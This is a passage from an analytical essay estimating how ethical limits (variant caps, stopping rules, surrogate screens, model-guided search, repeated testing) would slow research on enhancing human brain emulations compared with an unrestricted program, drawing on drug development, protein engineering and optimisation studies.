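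Emulated reviewers would need some protection from the program they review. If the program owns the hardware they run on, it could switch them off for decisions it dislikes, so someone else should host them. They should also be emulations of different people, because twelve copies of one person would miss the same things. Bostrom and Shulman describe an inspector with full access to a computer who reports whether anything illegal is happening and then discards her memories of the visit. This would protect the variants' privacy, since she couldn't later repeat any thoughts she had read, but she would have to accept a partial death at the end of every inspection.

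### Starting small and stopping early

Stopping rules, one of the moderate limits, can shorten a round. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 edits do harm, and that 400 of the harmful ones cause obvious trouble within ten subjective days. If researchers pause those 400 variants on day ten, the total time people live with harmful edits falls from 150,000 subjective days to 34,000. The remaining 600 variants can then use the freed hardware. If the software can run them at nearly 17 times human speed, the round takes about 38 days instead of 50.

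A competent unrestricted program would do the same to save hardware, so the constrained program gains no advantage. The two would differ over a variant who is miserable but scores very well, because the constrained program would have to stop running her. This could slow the research, since an edit's side effects might appear well before its benefits, as often happens with antidepressants. If the rule wrongly stopped one in five of the edits that would eventually have worked, a search for rare edits would need 25% more rounds.

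Storing failed copies reduces this loss. If researchers later find a way to relieve the distress, they can ask the paused variant's guardian for permission to resume the test where they stopped. If they had deleted the variant, they would have to start again with a new copy.

False alarms are a smaller problem. An automatic monitor that checks 1,000 variants once per subjective day would make 300,000 checks in a round. If one check in 10,000 raised a false alarm, there would be 30 unnecessary pauses, and one person spending an hour on each could investigate them all in about four working days. With ten variants, there would be about one false alarm every three rounds.

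Researchers can also limit the damage by introducing edits gradually:

- **Increasing the strength.** A variant might start with a weak form of an edit and move through five steps of ten subjective days each before the full test. This adds five calendar days at ten times human speed, so the round takes 55 days, a factor of 1.1. It works for an edit that changes how strongly a receptor responds. It doesn't work for one that either adds a connection or doesn't.
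- **Testing one of each kind.** If the 1,000 edits fall into 50 families, researchers could try one from each family for 30 subjective days before they start the rest. This adds three days at ten times human speed, or a few hours at 200 times, plus the time people need to look at the results. If a whole family turns out to cause psychosis, one person suffers instead of 20.

Neither precaution helps with harm that first appears on day 200. To catch such harm, the first 50 variants would have to complete the full 300 days before anyone else started. At ten times human speed, this would add 30 days and make the round 1.6 times as long. Running those 50 at 200 times human speed would cut the extra time to a day and a half, but only if the monitors could keep up.

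## Testing edits on systems that are not persons

Starting with a weak form of an edit limits the harm, but somebody still has to be the first to receive it. Under strict limits, researchers would need evidence from surrogates before that happened. These could be models of a single circuit or region, emulations of animals, or statistical models that predict neural activity or behaviour. No existing surrogate can screen an edit to a human mind, but researchers can work out how good one would have to be.

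### How much a screen would save

In the search for rare edits, one edit in 5,000 works, so a program that tests ten variants per round needs about 500 rounds to find it. Suppose a surrogate passes 5% of all edits and never rejects one that works. Only 250 of the 5,000 edits then remain for the program to test, which takes about 25 rounds. At 50 days a round, the search takes three and a half years instead of 68.

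The unrestricted program can use the same screen. With 1,000 variants, it then needs about one round to find a working edit instead of 5.5, so the ratio between the programs falls only from 91 to 25. If only the small program had the screen, the ratio would be below 5. With the screen, the unrestricted program finds about four working edits per round. If it could combine them in one brain, it would still progress about 100 times as fast as the small one.

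| Screen | Hit rate after screening | Rounds with 10 variants | Rounds with 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 500 | 5.5 | 91 |
| Passes 5% of edits, but misses half of those that work | 1 in 500 | 50 | 1.2 | 44 |
| Passes 5%, misses none | 1 in 250 | 25 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Passes 1%, misses none | 1 in 50 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Screening takes hardware too, which favours the small program. At a 5% pass rate, the small program has to screen 200 edits per round to fill its ten places, and the large program has to screen 20,000 to fill its 1,000. If each surrogate test used a tenth of a hardware unit for 300 subjective days, 20,000 tests would occupy all 10,000 units for 60 days, more than doubling the length of the large program's round. The small program could run its 200 tests on spare hardware in less than a day.

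If the effects of edits follow a bell curve centred on zero, the gap between the two programs is smaller to begin with, so screening matters less. Suppose the surrogate's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, and both programs test only the most promising 1% of their ideas on people. The best of ten variants then gains about 2.7 standard deviations instead of 1.5, and the best of 1,000 gains 4.2 instead of 3.2, so the ratio between them falls from 2.1 to about 1.6. Even a correlation of 0.2 would raise the small program's gain by a third.

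### Models of a piece of brain

The surrogate that needs the least computing power is a model of one circuit or region. A programmer could change the receptors in a simulated patch of cortex and see whether its activity stays stable, dies out or spreads like a seizure. This test would catch edits that would break any brain. But a patch of cortex has no attachments to other people, so the test couldn't show whether an edit would change them. It would also miss any effect that depends on distant regions working together.

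Some of the most accurate recent models learn to predict the tissue's activity from recordings, without representing any of its parts. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching videos. They trained the core of a neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, then froze this core and fitted only the rest of the network to each new mouse.

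Accuracy was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of video recordings to pass 0.65 for every new mouse, whereas models trained from scratch on one animal needed more than an hour. The model also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other images that were unlike anything in its training. For the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned to the angle of an edge, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

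This is strong evidence that a model can generalise to new animals and new images, but screening requires it to generalise to an altered brain. The network predicts neural activity from a video and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size. It has no receptors or synapses to edit, and all its training data came from unedited mice. Wang and colleagues note that it also covers only parts of the visual system during passive viewing. An enhancement program could still use such a model as a standard of normal activity and investigate an edited emulation whose visual cortex departs from it, but only after the test on a person had begun.

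Models of this kind make very large searches possible. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images for each neuron, far more than anyone could show a mouse. Its main stated limitation is that its conclusions rest on the model instead of direct experiments. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the model tended to place the region of the screen that each neuron responds to closer to the centre than a standard method did, which could be a bias in the model or a better estimate. An enhancement program would face the same doubt whenever its surrogate predicted something surprising.

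A larger model would miss less, but a large enough part of a brain may have moral claims of its own. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has fewer neurons than a fruit fly's brain, so few people would worry about it. But surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop a child's seizures, and many of these children go on to talk, attend school and make friends. An emulation of half a brain could therefore be a person, and nobody knows how small a part would have to be for researchers to safely assume that it isn't.

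### Emulated animals and the record of real ones

An emulated mouse would learn, sleep and behave, so testing an edit on it could reveal memory loss, addiction or a harm that appears after 200 days. The mouse could not report feeling strange, and the test would not show how the edit affects language or a person's values.

Mouse emulations would probably arrive before human ones. Schons optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could be built in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer than that, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. By his figures for the simplest neuron models, emulating a human brain takes about 20,000 graphics processors and a mouse brain about 20, so the hardware for one human emulation could run roughly 1,000 mouse emulations.

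Drug development shows what can go wrong. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's progress report *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals fail to win approval, mostly because problems with safety or effectiveness emerge only in human trials. This figure includes drugs that were safe but didn't work and leaves out the drugs that animal tests stopped, so it isn't the error rate of animal tests.

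The value of a screen depends on how many candidates would succeed without it. If 10% of drugs succeed after animal testing and 1 in 200 would have succeeded without it, animal testing raises the success rate twentyfold, as in the running example. Nobody knows the second figure, because nobody gives people drugs that haven't been tested on animals. So a surrogate could be very useful even if nine out of ten edits that pass it later fail.

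But a high average hit rate would not prevent an occasional disaster. In 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody for autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. Monkeys had tolerated up to 500 times the planned human dose without ill effects. Within minutes all six had a severe immune reaction, and several of their organs failed. The antibody acts on a molecule that works differently in monkeys, so testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger. An edit could likewise seem safe in mice and still harm people if it acted on something that differs between the two species.

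Scientists responded by developing laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells, which the FDA says can now predict such reactions. In April 2025 the agency published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, a plan to rely more on such methods, including miniature organs grown from human cells and computer models of toxicity. The agency aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, as The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?* reported.

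A year later the agency rated all eight of its goals as achieved or exceeded, although it had only laid the foundation for one of them, a public repository of toxicity data. It had issued guidance that reduces or removes six-month primate studies for antibody drugs, and it expects this to spare hundreds of primates a year. It had also qualified its first AI tool, which, according to Fierce Biotech, reads liver images. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (Craven, 2026) describes a paper by a group of experts who saw an early impact but expected difficulty in scaling up the methods and getting other countries to accept them. So far the changes mainly concern which evidence regulators will accept. It will take longer to learn whether the new methods predict harm to people better than animal tests do.

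Under draft guidance from March 2026, developers should define what they want to use a method for. This rule would suit an enhancement program well. The program could use a patch of cortex to test for seizures and a mouse to test for memory loss, without treating a pass on either test as evidence that an edit is safe in general.

Animal emulations may suffer too. If researchers tried each edit on ten emulated mice, finding the one edit in 5,000 that works would take 50,000 mice. The twentyfold screen would cut the number of people from 5,000 to 250, so about ten mice would be used for each person spared. Many people would accept this trade, but under Sandberg's principle of treating a virtual animal like the real one, any suffering by the mice would still matter morally. In Live Science he suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Either would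 make the screen worse at detecting edits that cause pain.

### Predicting what people would choose

A third kind of surrogate predicts behaviour without modelling the brain. The best-known example is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by training Meta's language model Llama on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

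The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It did better than these models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the original Llama on logical reasoning, which the team had kept out of the training data.

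Centaur has no neurons to edit, so researchers would have to describe an edit in words, perhaps by adding to the instructions that the participant learns twice as fast. It is doubtful that Centaur's predictions would reflect the change. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to answer "J" every time. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks, though less well than with the correct instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of answers.

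A screen would also have to produce the behaviour of someone who doesn't exist yet, which is harder than predicting a real person's next choice. A prediction that someone will repeat her last choice is often right, but a simulated person who followed that rule would never change her mind. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game in which one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds switched after 50 choices. People notice such a switch within several choices and start choosing the other option, but in some runs Centaur never did. On another task, where Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left.

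Binz and colleagues also report that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. They count this in Centaur's favour as a model of ordinary people, but it would be a handicap in testing edits, because the more an edit changes how someone thinks, the less she resembles the people in the training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that Centaur covers three of five broad areas of ability and lacks visual-spatial and sensory-motor skills, so it could not screen edits to those. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, goes further, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

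The best counter-evidence comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). Strittmatter also co-wrote Namazova's critique. AI agents invented theories of how people choose between two products, designed experiments to tell the theories apart, and ran those experiments on Centaur alone. After 25 cycles, the team tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories the agents started from. Theories that the same system developed from those ten human experiments had an error of 0.018.

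Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce behaviour exactly if it only has to show which of two theories is better. The same could be true of edits, since a surrogate that ranked them correctly would be useful even if it got every effect size wrong. But their result comes from a single run on one simple type of task, close to what Centaur had trained on. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the training data, as experiments on enhancement edits would almost by definition.

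### Checking the screen against people

Researchers developed the blood-cell test for reactions like the one to TGN1412 because six people had that reaction. They would have to calibrate any surrogate test for edits in a similar way, by comparing its predictions with the results of person-level tests, in which a whole emulation lives with the edit.

Checking a surrogate's predictions takes few people if the outcome is common. If half of all edits cause obvious harm, testing 100 variants would show how often the surrogate predicts harm correctly, to within about ten percentage points. A program testing ten variants per round could do this in ten rounds. Rare benefits would take many more people. If one screened edit in 250 works, seeing ten successes would take about 2,500 variants, or 250 rounds over 34 years. A small program would therefore learn to trust its surrogate to detect harm long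 before it could trust it to detect enhancement.

Finding out which good edits the surrogate rejects would be even harder. Researchers would have to try rejected edits on people, which strict limits forbid unless other evidence supports those edits. A program under strict limits might therefore use a screen for decades without learning that it rejects half the edits that work. In the running example, losing those edits would double the search from 25 rounds to 50. If the screen rejected every useful edit of a certain kind, such as those that improve language but do nothing for mice, the program would never find one.

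### If emulation requires understanding

Surrogates matter most if researchers can run a brain without knowing how it works, as Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis about a complete list of parts implies. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, argues that this is much harder than working out what the parts do. One example is the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts when a baby suckles. The bursts are easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model that reproduced them from the properties of the individual cells, even though they knew what behaviour they were looking for.

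Other neurons help an animal avoid food that made it sick hours earlier, through chemical changes that can last eight hours. Someone who tested those cells assuming that only the last few seconds mattered would get data that made no sense. Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand functional components, because about 20,000 genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. He therefore expects a working emulation to look like a readable program, with named parts that do identifiable jobs and a database of one person's memories and habits.

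One commenter on his essay proposes skipping the neuroscience by recording everything a mouse senses and does, then training a network until it behaves the same way. The network might be a convincing copy, but like the visual cortex model, it would have no receptors to edit.

An edit that mimics a drug changes something whose role biologists partly know, and plenty of drugs alter the mind without breaking it. Random changes are therefore too pessimistic a comparison for such edits. Byrnes writes that an opaque copy of a brain, unlike his readable program, "mostly just breaks" if someone changes random bits. If edits failed that often, working ones would be far rarer than 1 in 5,000, and the ratio between the programs would be close to 100.

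If Byrnes is right, researchers would start with a good idea of which component limits working memory, and could test a changed version of that component by itself. If one edit in ten worked, a program testing ten variants at a time would need about 1.5 rounds on average to find one that worked. A program testing 1,000 at a time would need one round, so mass copying would save very little time.

However, knowing what a component does would not tell researchers how a person would live with a different one. Byrnes says people might give a readable emulation ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its natural drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price, and he calls such experiments extraordinarily dangerous. Either change might still raise the emulation's scores on memory and problem-solving, so understanding the brain would probably reduce the number of people needed to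 find an edit much more than the number needed to show that it is safe.

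## Learning more from each test on a person

Even after screening its edits, a program has to try some on people, and a capped program can try only a few at a time. It could learn more from each test by using identical copies as controls, using a model of earlier results to choose the next edit, ending tests of weak edits early, or measuring more accurately. The unrestricted program can do all of this too, so a method lowers the slowdown factor only if it helps the capped program more. A cautious program would also prefer small, reversible edits, but these are harder to test and may never lead to the largest improvements.

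### Copies as controls

In an ordinary trial, researchers treat one group, leave another alone and compare the averages. People differ so much that a real effect can easily get lost among the differences. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. For a medium effect, half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a small correction raises this to 64.

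Copies of one person start with the same abilities, so their test scores vary only as much as one person's would. If 80% of the variation in scores lies between people, copies have a fifth of the usual variance, and a group that would need 64 people needs only about 13 copies (64 × 0.2). The 80% is plausible for intelligence tests, since an error of 7 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 implies a share of about 78%.

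A well-run ordinary trial would need a group smaller than 64, though, because researchers can test every volunteer before and after the intervention. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first score cuts the group to about 23. Compared with that trial, using copies reduces the number of subjects by a little less than half.

A cap on variants doesn't count unedited copies, so researchers can still make a test more precise by adding controls. Ten edited copies and 19 unedited ones give about the same precision as 13 of each. The extra controls must consent and need somewhere to live, but they don't face the risks of the edit.

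However, as with Shulman's single template, the result may hold only for the person copied. Suppose an edit helps people by half a standard deviation on average, but the standard deviation of its effect between people is just as large. About 16% of people would then get no benefit or be worse off, and a trial on one person can't reveal this.

A better design is to recruit several people and run one edited and one unedited copy of each. If the edit affects everyone equally, 13 such pairs measure its effect about as precisely as 13 edited and 13 unedited copies of the same person. If the effect varies as much as in the example, the program needs about 20 pairs, which means scanning 20 people, but the result then provides evidence about people in general. A program meant to improve only one person can ignore how the effect varies between people.

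Using copies helps the unrestricted program just as much, because it cuts the number of tests per edit by the same factor whatever the program's size. The running example's figures for noisy tests are already based on copies of one person, so using them doesn't lower the ratios further.

Both programs would struggle to detect small effects. The number of copies needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations (1.5 IQ points) takes 25 times as many copies as detecting a gain of 0.5 standard deviations. That is more than 300 copies per group, or over 30 rounds for a program capped at ten variants. If the edit is reversible and its effects fade quickly, researchers could switch it on and off several times and compare the same variant's results with and without it, which needs fewer people but makes the test longer.

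### Choosing the next edit from a model

Shulman's unrestricted program breeds from its best performers and learns little else from the rest. Bayesian optimisation uses every result, including the failures, to decide what to test next:

1. Researchers test a few edits, often chosen at random.
2. They fit a statistical model that predicts the effect of every untested edit and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
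3. A rule picks the next edit by weighing the predicted gain against the uncertainty. One simple rule adds them. If edit A should gain 3 points, give or take 1, and edit B should gain 2, give or take 4, their totals are 4 and 6, so the program tests B.
4. Researchers add the result to the data, refit the model and repeat.

Active learning is a broader name for methods that choose their own next data in this way.

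*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that tested such methods under conditions much like those of a capped program. In the competition, 65 teams wrote algorithms to find good settings for machine-learning software. Each algorithm had 16 rounds of eight tests and no information about the problem except the scores. At 50 days a round, an enhancement program would complete 16 rounds in a little over two years.

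Of the 65 entries, 61 beat random search. The winner did as well with 128 tests as random search did with about 15,500, or 121 times as many. To match standard packages with their default settings, random search needed between 1.2 and 21.5 times as many tests. The three packages that bred and selected solutions, as Shulman's program does, came last, at 1.2 to 2.3 times. The difference in quality was much smaller than the difference in the number of tests. On a scale where the best known solution scores 100, random search scored 76 after 128 tests and the winner scored 94.

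*Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a later review, credits the competition with helping to improve general-purpose optimisers. Laboratories have since used similar methods to control physical experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed comparisons of model-guided search with other methods, usually random sampling, in materials science and chemistry. Model-guided search typically needed a sixth as many experiments to reach a given result. The reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold and tended to be larger when there were more variables. Most of the comparisons reused old data instead of running new experiments.

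In one study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists competed with an optimiser to improve the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken their average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. It would therefore be sensible for a program with ten variants to let neuroscientists choose its first round.

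Protein engineering is a closer comparison, because researchers change a working biological system without fully understanding it. In *Low-N protein engineering with data-efficient deep learning*, Biswas, Khimulya and colleagues (2020) needed measurements of as few as 24 mutants to guide a computer search through ten million sequences. They tried this on a fluorescent protein and on an enzyme. The best designs from a single round were as active as those from earlier projects that had tested huge numbers of mutants over several years. However, their model had already learned from natural sequences what working proteins look like. Nobody has a comparable collection of working brains with different wiring, so an enhancement program would start with much less data.

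Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, altered five positions in an enzyme, which allows 3.2 million combinations. They measured 216 random variants, trained a model on them, and tested two batches of 90 that the model proposed. They raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93% after testing about 0.01% of the combinations. They did not compare this with the conventional method in the laboratory. In simulations on two other proteins, for which earlier experiments had measured almost every combination, their method beat both random sampling and the average conventional search.

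A program capped at ten people per round would need about 40 rounds, or five and a half years, to test the same 396 variants. An unrestricted program could follow the original schedule and finish in three rounds, or 150 days, which is about 13 times as fast. The capped program might need fewer tests in total, since it could update its model after every ten people instead of every 90.

The unrestricted program probably gains less from using a model to choose its tests. Adesiji and colleagues find that a model's advantage over random sampling peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable property, then shrinks as random sampling covers more of the possibilities. With 20 adjustable properties, the peak would be at 200 to 400 tests. A capped program reaches that number after 20 to 40 rounds, while an unrestricted one passes it during its first round, before its model has any data.

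If a model cuts the tests needed to find the one edit in 5,000 by the typical factor of six, the small program needs about 84 rounds instead of 500. The unrestricted program needs about 2.2 instead of 5.5. Its reduction is smaller because it chooses its first 1,000 edits blindly, so the ratio between the two programs falls from 91 to just under 40.

Even that may be too hopeful for rare edits. A model can learn from failures only if some come closer to working than others. If 4,999 edits do nothing, testing one of those gives no clue about which edit works. The model would help much more if edits similar to the good one also worked a little.

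A large program also has to avoid testing near-duplicates in the same round. According to *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE*, testing only the mutants with the highest predictions produces data too uniform to train the next model well. In simulations on 20 proteins, the paper's method, FolDE, found 23% more of the top tenth of mutants than the best competing method. But most of that gain came from a language model's predictions of how natural each mutant looked, and choosing more varied batches had little effect.

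### Small steps and distant improvements

A research program that makes small changes and keeps only those that help is less likely to cripple anyone, and it can undo its last step. But it may stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a better combination exists further away.

Yang and colleagues chose their enzyme because it seemed likely to have this problem. Single mutations at each of the five positions gave no significant improvement, and combining the most promising ones also failed. None of the mutations in the winning variant had looked clearly useful alone, so anyone taking one small step at a time would have had no reason to make them.

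They found the winner by changing all five positions at once in their first 216 variants. This was fairly safe because the starting enzyme was unusually stable, and nearly all the variants still worked to some degree. If Shulman is right that most single edits harm a brain, making five untried edits at once would probably do much more harm.

Small steps did much better in *Optimizing enzyme thermostability by combining multiple mutations using protein language model*, where the goal was to help an enzyme withstand heat. Guided by 99 measurements, a model searched about 260,000 combinations of known single mutations. The team tested 50 of these combinations, and all were more stable than the original enzyme. The best combined 13 mutations, each a small and familiar step, into a large change.

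Results from the 2020 competition also support staying close to what works. The strongest standard package fitted its model mainly to the region around its best solution so far, and six of the top ten teams used it. The second-placed team took half of its suggestions from this package and half from one that searched more widely. This mixture scored 93, compared with 89 and 88 for the two packages alone. A capped program could do the same by making small changes in five of its ten variants and larger changes in the other five, if it could justify the extra risk to the five people with larger changes.

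The gap between the programs widens when an improvement requires several edits at once. Suppose that each of two edits lowers a score by one point alone, but together they raise it by five. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 possible edits, so testing them all takes 495 rounds at ten variants per round and five rounds at 1,000. A model might find the pair sooner, but only if it had data on other pairs. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* explains that models can make larger jumps and so avoid local optima, but that researchers still need ways to tell how common such interactions are in a particular protein. Nobody can yet tell this for brains either. The effects of edits that imitate common gene variants probably add up well enough for small steps to work. New kinds of neurons or connections might not help at all without several matching changes.

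### Stopping weak candidates early

Successive halving gives many candidates a short test, drops the worst half, gives the rest a longer test, and repeats. Testing ten variants for 300 days takes 3,000 subjective days. The same total can cover 32 edits:

| Stage | Variants still running | Days added to each test | Total subjective days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 37.5 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 16 | 37.5 | 600 |
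| 3 | 8 | 75 | 600 |
| 4 | 4 | 150 | 600 |

Only four variants complete the full 300 days. Such methods can save a lot of computing in machine learning. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) combined early stopping with random search and was more than ten times as fast as competing methods on some problems.

Whether a capped program may do this depends on what the cap limits. If it limits how many people receive an edit in each round, 32 is too many, and early stopping only shortens the tests of weak candidates. If it limits how many variants run at once, the program can test the 32 in batches of up to ten. At ten times human speed, the round then takes 65 days instead of 50. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of 32 is about a third better than the best of ten, which barely makes up for the longer round.

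Early stopping shortens the search for rare edits, but it speeds up the unrestricted program by at least as large a factor. The small program would find a one-in-5,000 edit in about 28 years instead of 68. The unrestricted program could test 3,200 edits per round without more hardware and finish in about three and a half months instead of nine, if the emulations still being tested at the end can run at 25 times human speed. Early stopping mainly saves computing power, and a capped program already has more of that than it needs.

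The method fails when early results are a poor guide to later ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) points out that successive halving implicitly assumes that a candidate it drops would not have overtaken the others. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this assumption on curves showing how the error rates of machine-learning methods change with more data. About 14% of the curves were irregular. In some, for example, the error rate rose with more data or fell suddenly after a long flat stretch. Successive halving almost always chose the best or second-best method from a group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when the curves crossed frequently.

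The successes lost to early stopping are usually those that start slowly. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) studied a method that evolves neural networks. A cut-off after three generations saved 41.6% of the computation but stopped 8 of the 83 runs that would have succeeded, all of which had started slowly. Losing about a tenth of the good runs was acceptable there because nobody is harmed when a computer run ends early.

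An enhancement program could lose much more. If an edit's benefit appears only after 100 days, it can't affect the first two cuts, on days 37.5 and 75. The edit then has a one in four chance of surviving both. Only eight of the 32 edits get far enough to show such a benefit, fewer than the ten the program could have tested in full. Early side effects would lower the edit's chance further. Researchers would still see harms that appear on day 200, because the finalists complete the test, but they would have only four variants left to choose from. If half of all edits cause late harm regardless of their early scores, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four finalists are harmful, compared with about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten would be if ten edits were tested in full.

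Researchers can reduce these losses by using more than the latest score. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) notes that successive halving ignores the trend, so it would drop a variant who was behind but improving quickly. Yan and colleagues report that predicting the rest of the curve often works no better than picking whichever candidate is currently ahead. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) describes using a model and intermediate measurements to choose how an experiment should continue. Changes in an emulation's brain activity on day 30 might predict her memory on day 300, but only if researchers had followed enough earlier variants to the end to learn the connection.

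Early stopping works worst for small edits. With an error of 7 points and a spread of one point, the best of the 32 edits would fail the first cut nearly four times in ten. Large harms are much easier to detect, so a sensible program would use early cuts to remove obviously bad edits and wait until later to rank the promising ones.

### Measuring more accurately

Drug companies have tried a version of brute-force search, with disappointing results. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite an estimate that new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules each chemist could make per year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies were screening more candidates with tests that had become worse at predicting what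 would help patients.

Their mathematical model gives each candidate two numbers, a score on a laboratory test and a true outcome in patients. The correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A company accepts candidates whose scores exceed a cut-off, and the share of these that really work is

P(high score and good outcome) ÷ P(high score)

Testing more candidates lets the company raise its cut-off, so a larger share of those it selects are good. But when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between test scores and actual quality by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, often improves this share more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. If the correlation is very low, testing more candidates hardly helps, because the highest scores are mostly luck.

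In the model, several mediocre tests also don't replace one good test. If a tenth of candidates would succeed and each test accepts the top tenth, finding one success takes 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. It takes 33 candidates with two tests that have correlations of 0.7, and 70 with three that have correlations of 0.6. A second test can lower the success rate if it mostly repeats the first and predicts the outcome poorly. An enhancement program that already uses one puzzle test would therefore learn more from asking a variant's friends about her than from adding another puzzle.

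The selection formula, in which the gain is intensity times accuracy times spread, gives a similar result when the edits' effects follow a bell curve. Picking the best of 10 variants measured with an accuracy of 0.7 gains 1.54 × 0.7, or 1.08 standard deviations of the edits' effects. Picking the best of 1,000 measured with an accuracy of 0.3 gains 3.24 × 0.3, or 0.97 standard deviations. Raising the accuracy of the larger program from 0.3 to 0.4 would help as much as testing about 75,000 variants instead of 1,000.

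Repeating a test is the simplest way to improve accuracy. Suppose again that edits have a spread of one point and a single score has an error of 7 points:

| Variants | Tests on each | Accuracy | Total tests | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 49 | 0.7 | 490 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 0.7 | 49,000 | 2.3 |

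Researchers would learn more from giving ten people 49 tests each than from giving 1,000 people five each, even though it takes about a tenth as many tests. Spread over 300 days, 49 tests would be about one every six days. Practice would raise the scores, so researchers would need many different versions of the test and would have to compare variants with unedited copies who had practised just as much.

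The small program gains more from repeated testing than the unrestricted one. With one test per person, the unrestricted program's advantage was a factor of nearly six. If both programs test everyone 49 times and divide their variants between edits as well as they can, the advantage falls to about 2.3. With perfect tests, it would still be 2.1.

The unrestricted program can also save a variant's state, start 49 copies from it, give each copy one test and delete them all in an afternoon. Each copy takes its test without having practised on the others. Constrained programs would find this hard to do, because they would have to ask each copy for consent and then store her or give her a life.

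Better measurement makes small edits more practical because it can detect gains that a single test would miss. It doesn't help a program find a distant combination it has never tried. In the search for one edit in 5,000, it would reduce false alarms but does little to speed up the search, because the delay comes from the number of edits to try.

Repeating tests also has a limit. Scannell and Bosley distinguish a test's reliability, or how consistent its results are when repeated, from its validity, or how well it measures what it is meant to measure. More tests make a score more reliable, but if puzzles measure only skill at puzzles, even a thousand of them can't show whether someone has become wiser. Drug companies also never directly measure most of the correlations in Scannell and Bosley's model, as the two point out. An enhancement program would have the same difficulty, because it would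 have to follow variants for years to find out how well a 300-day test predicts their later sanity and attachments.

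## Checking against research that ethical limits have slowed

The estimates so far depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Past restrictions on research offer a partial check, because a few changed the pace of a field in ways economists could measure by counting publications. The best-measured case began in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research.

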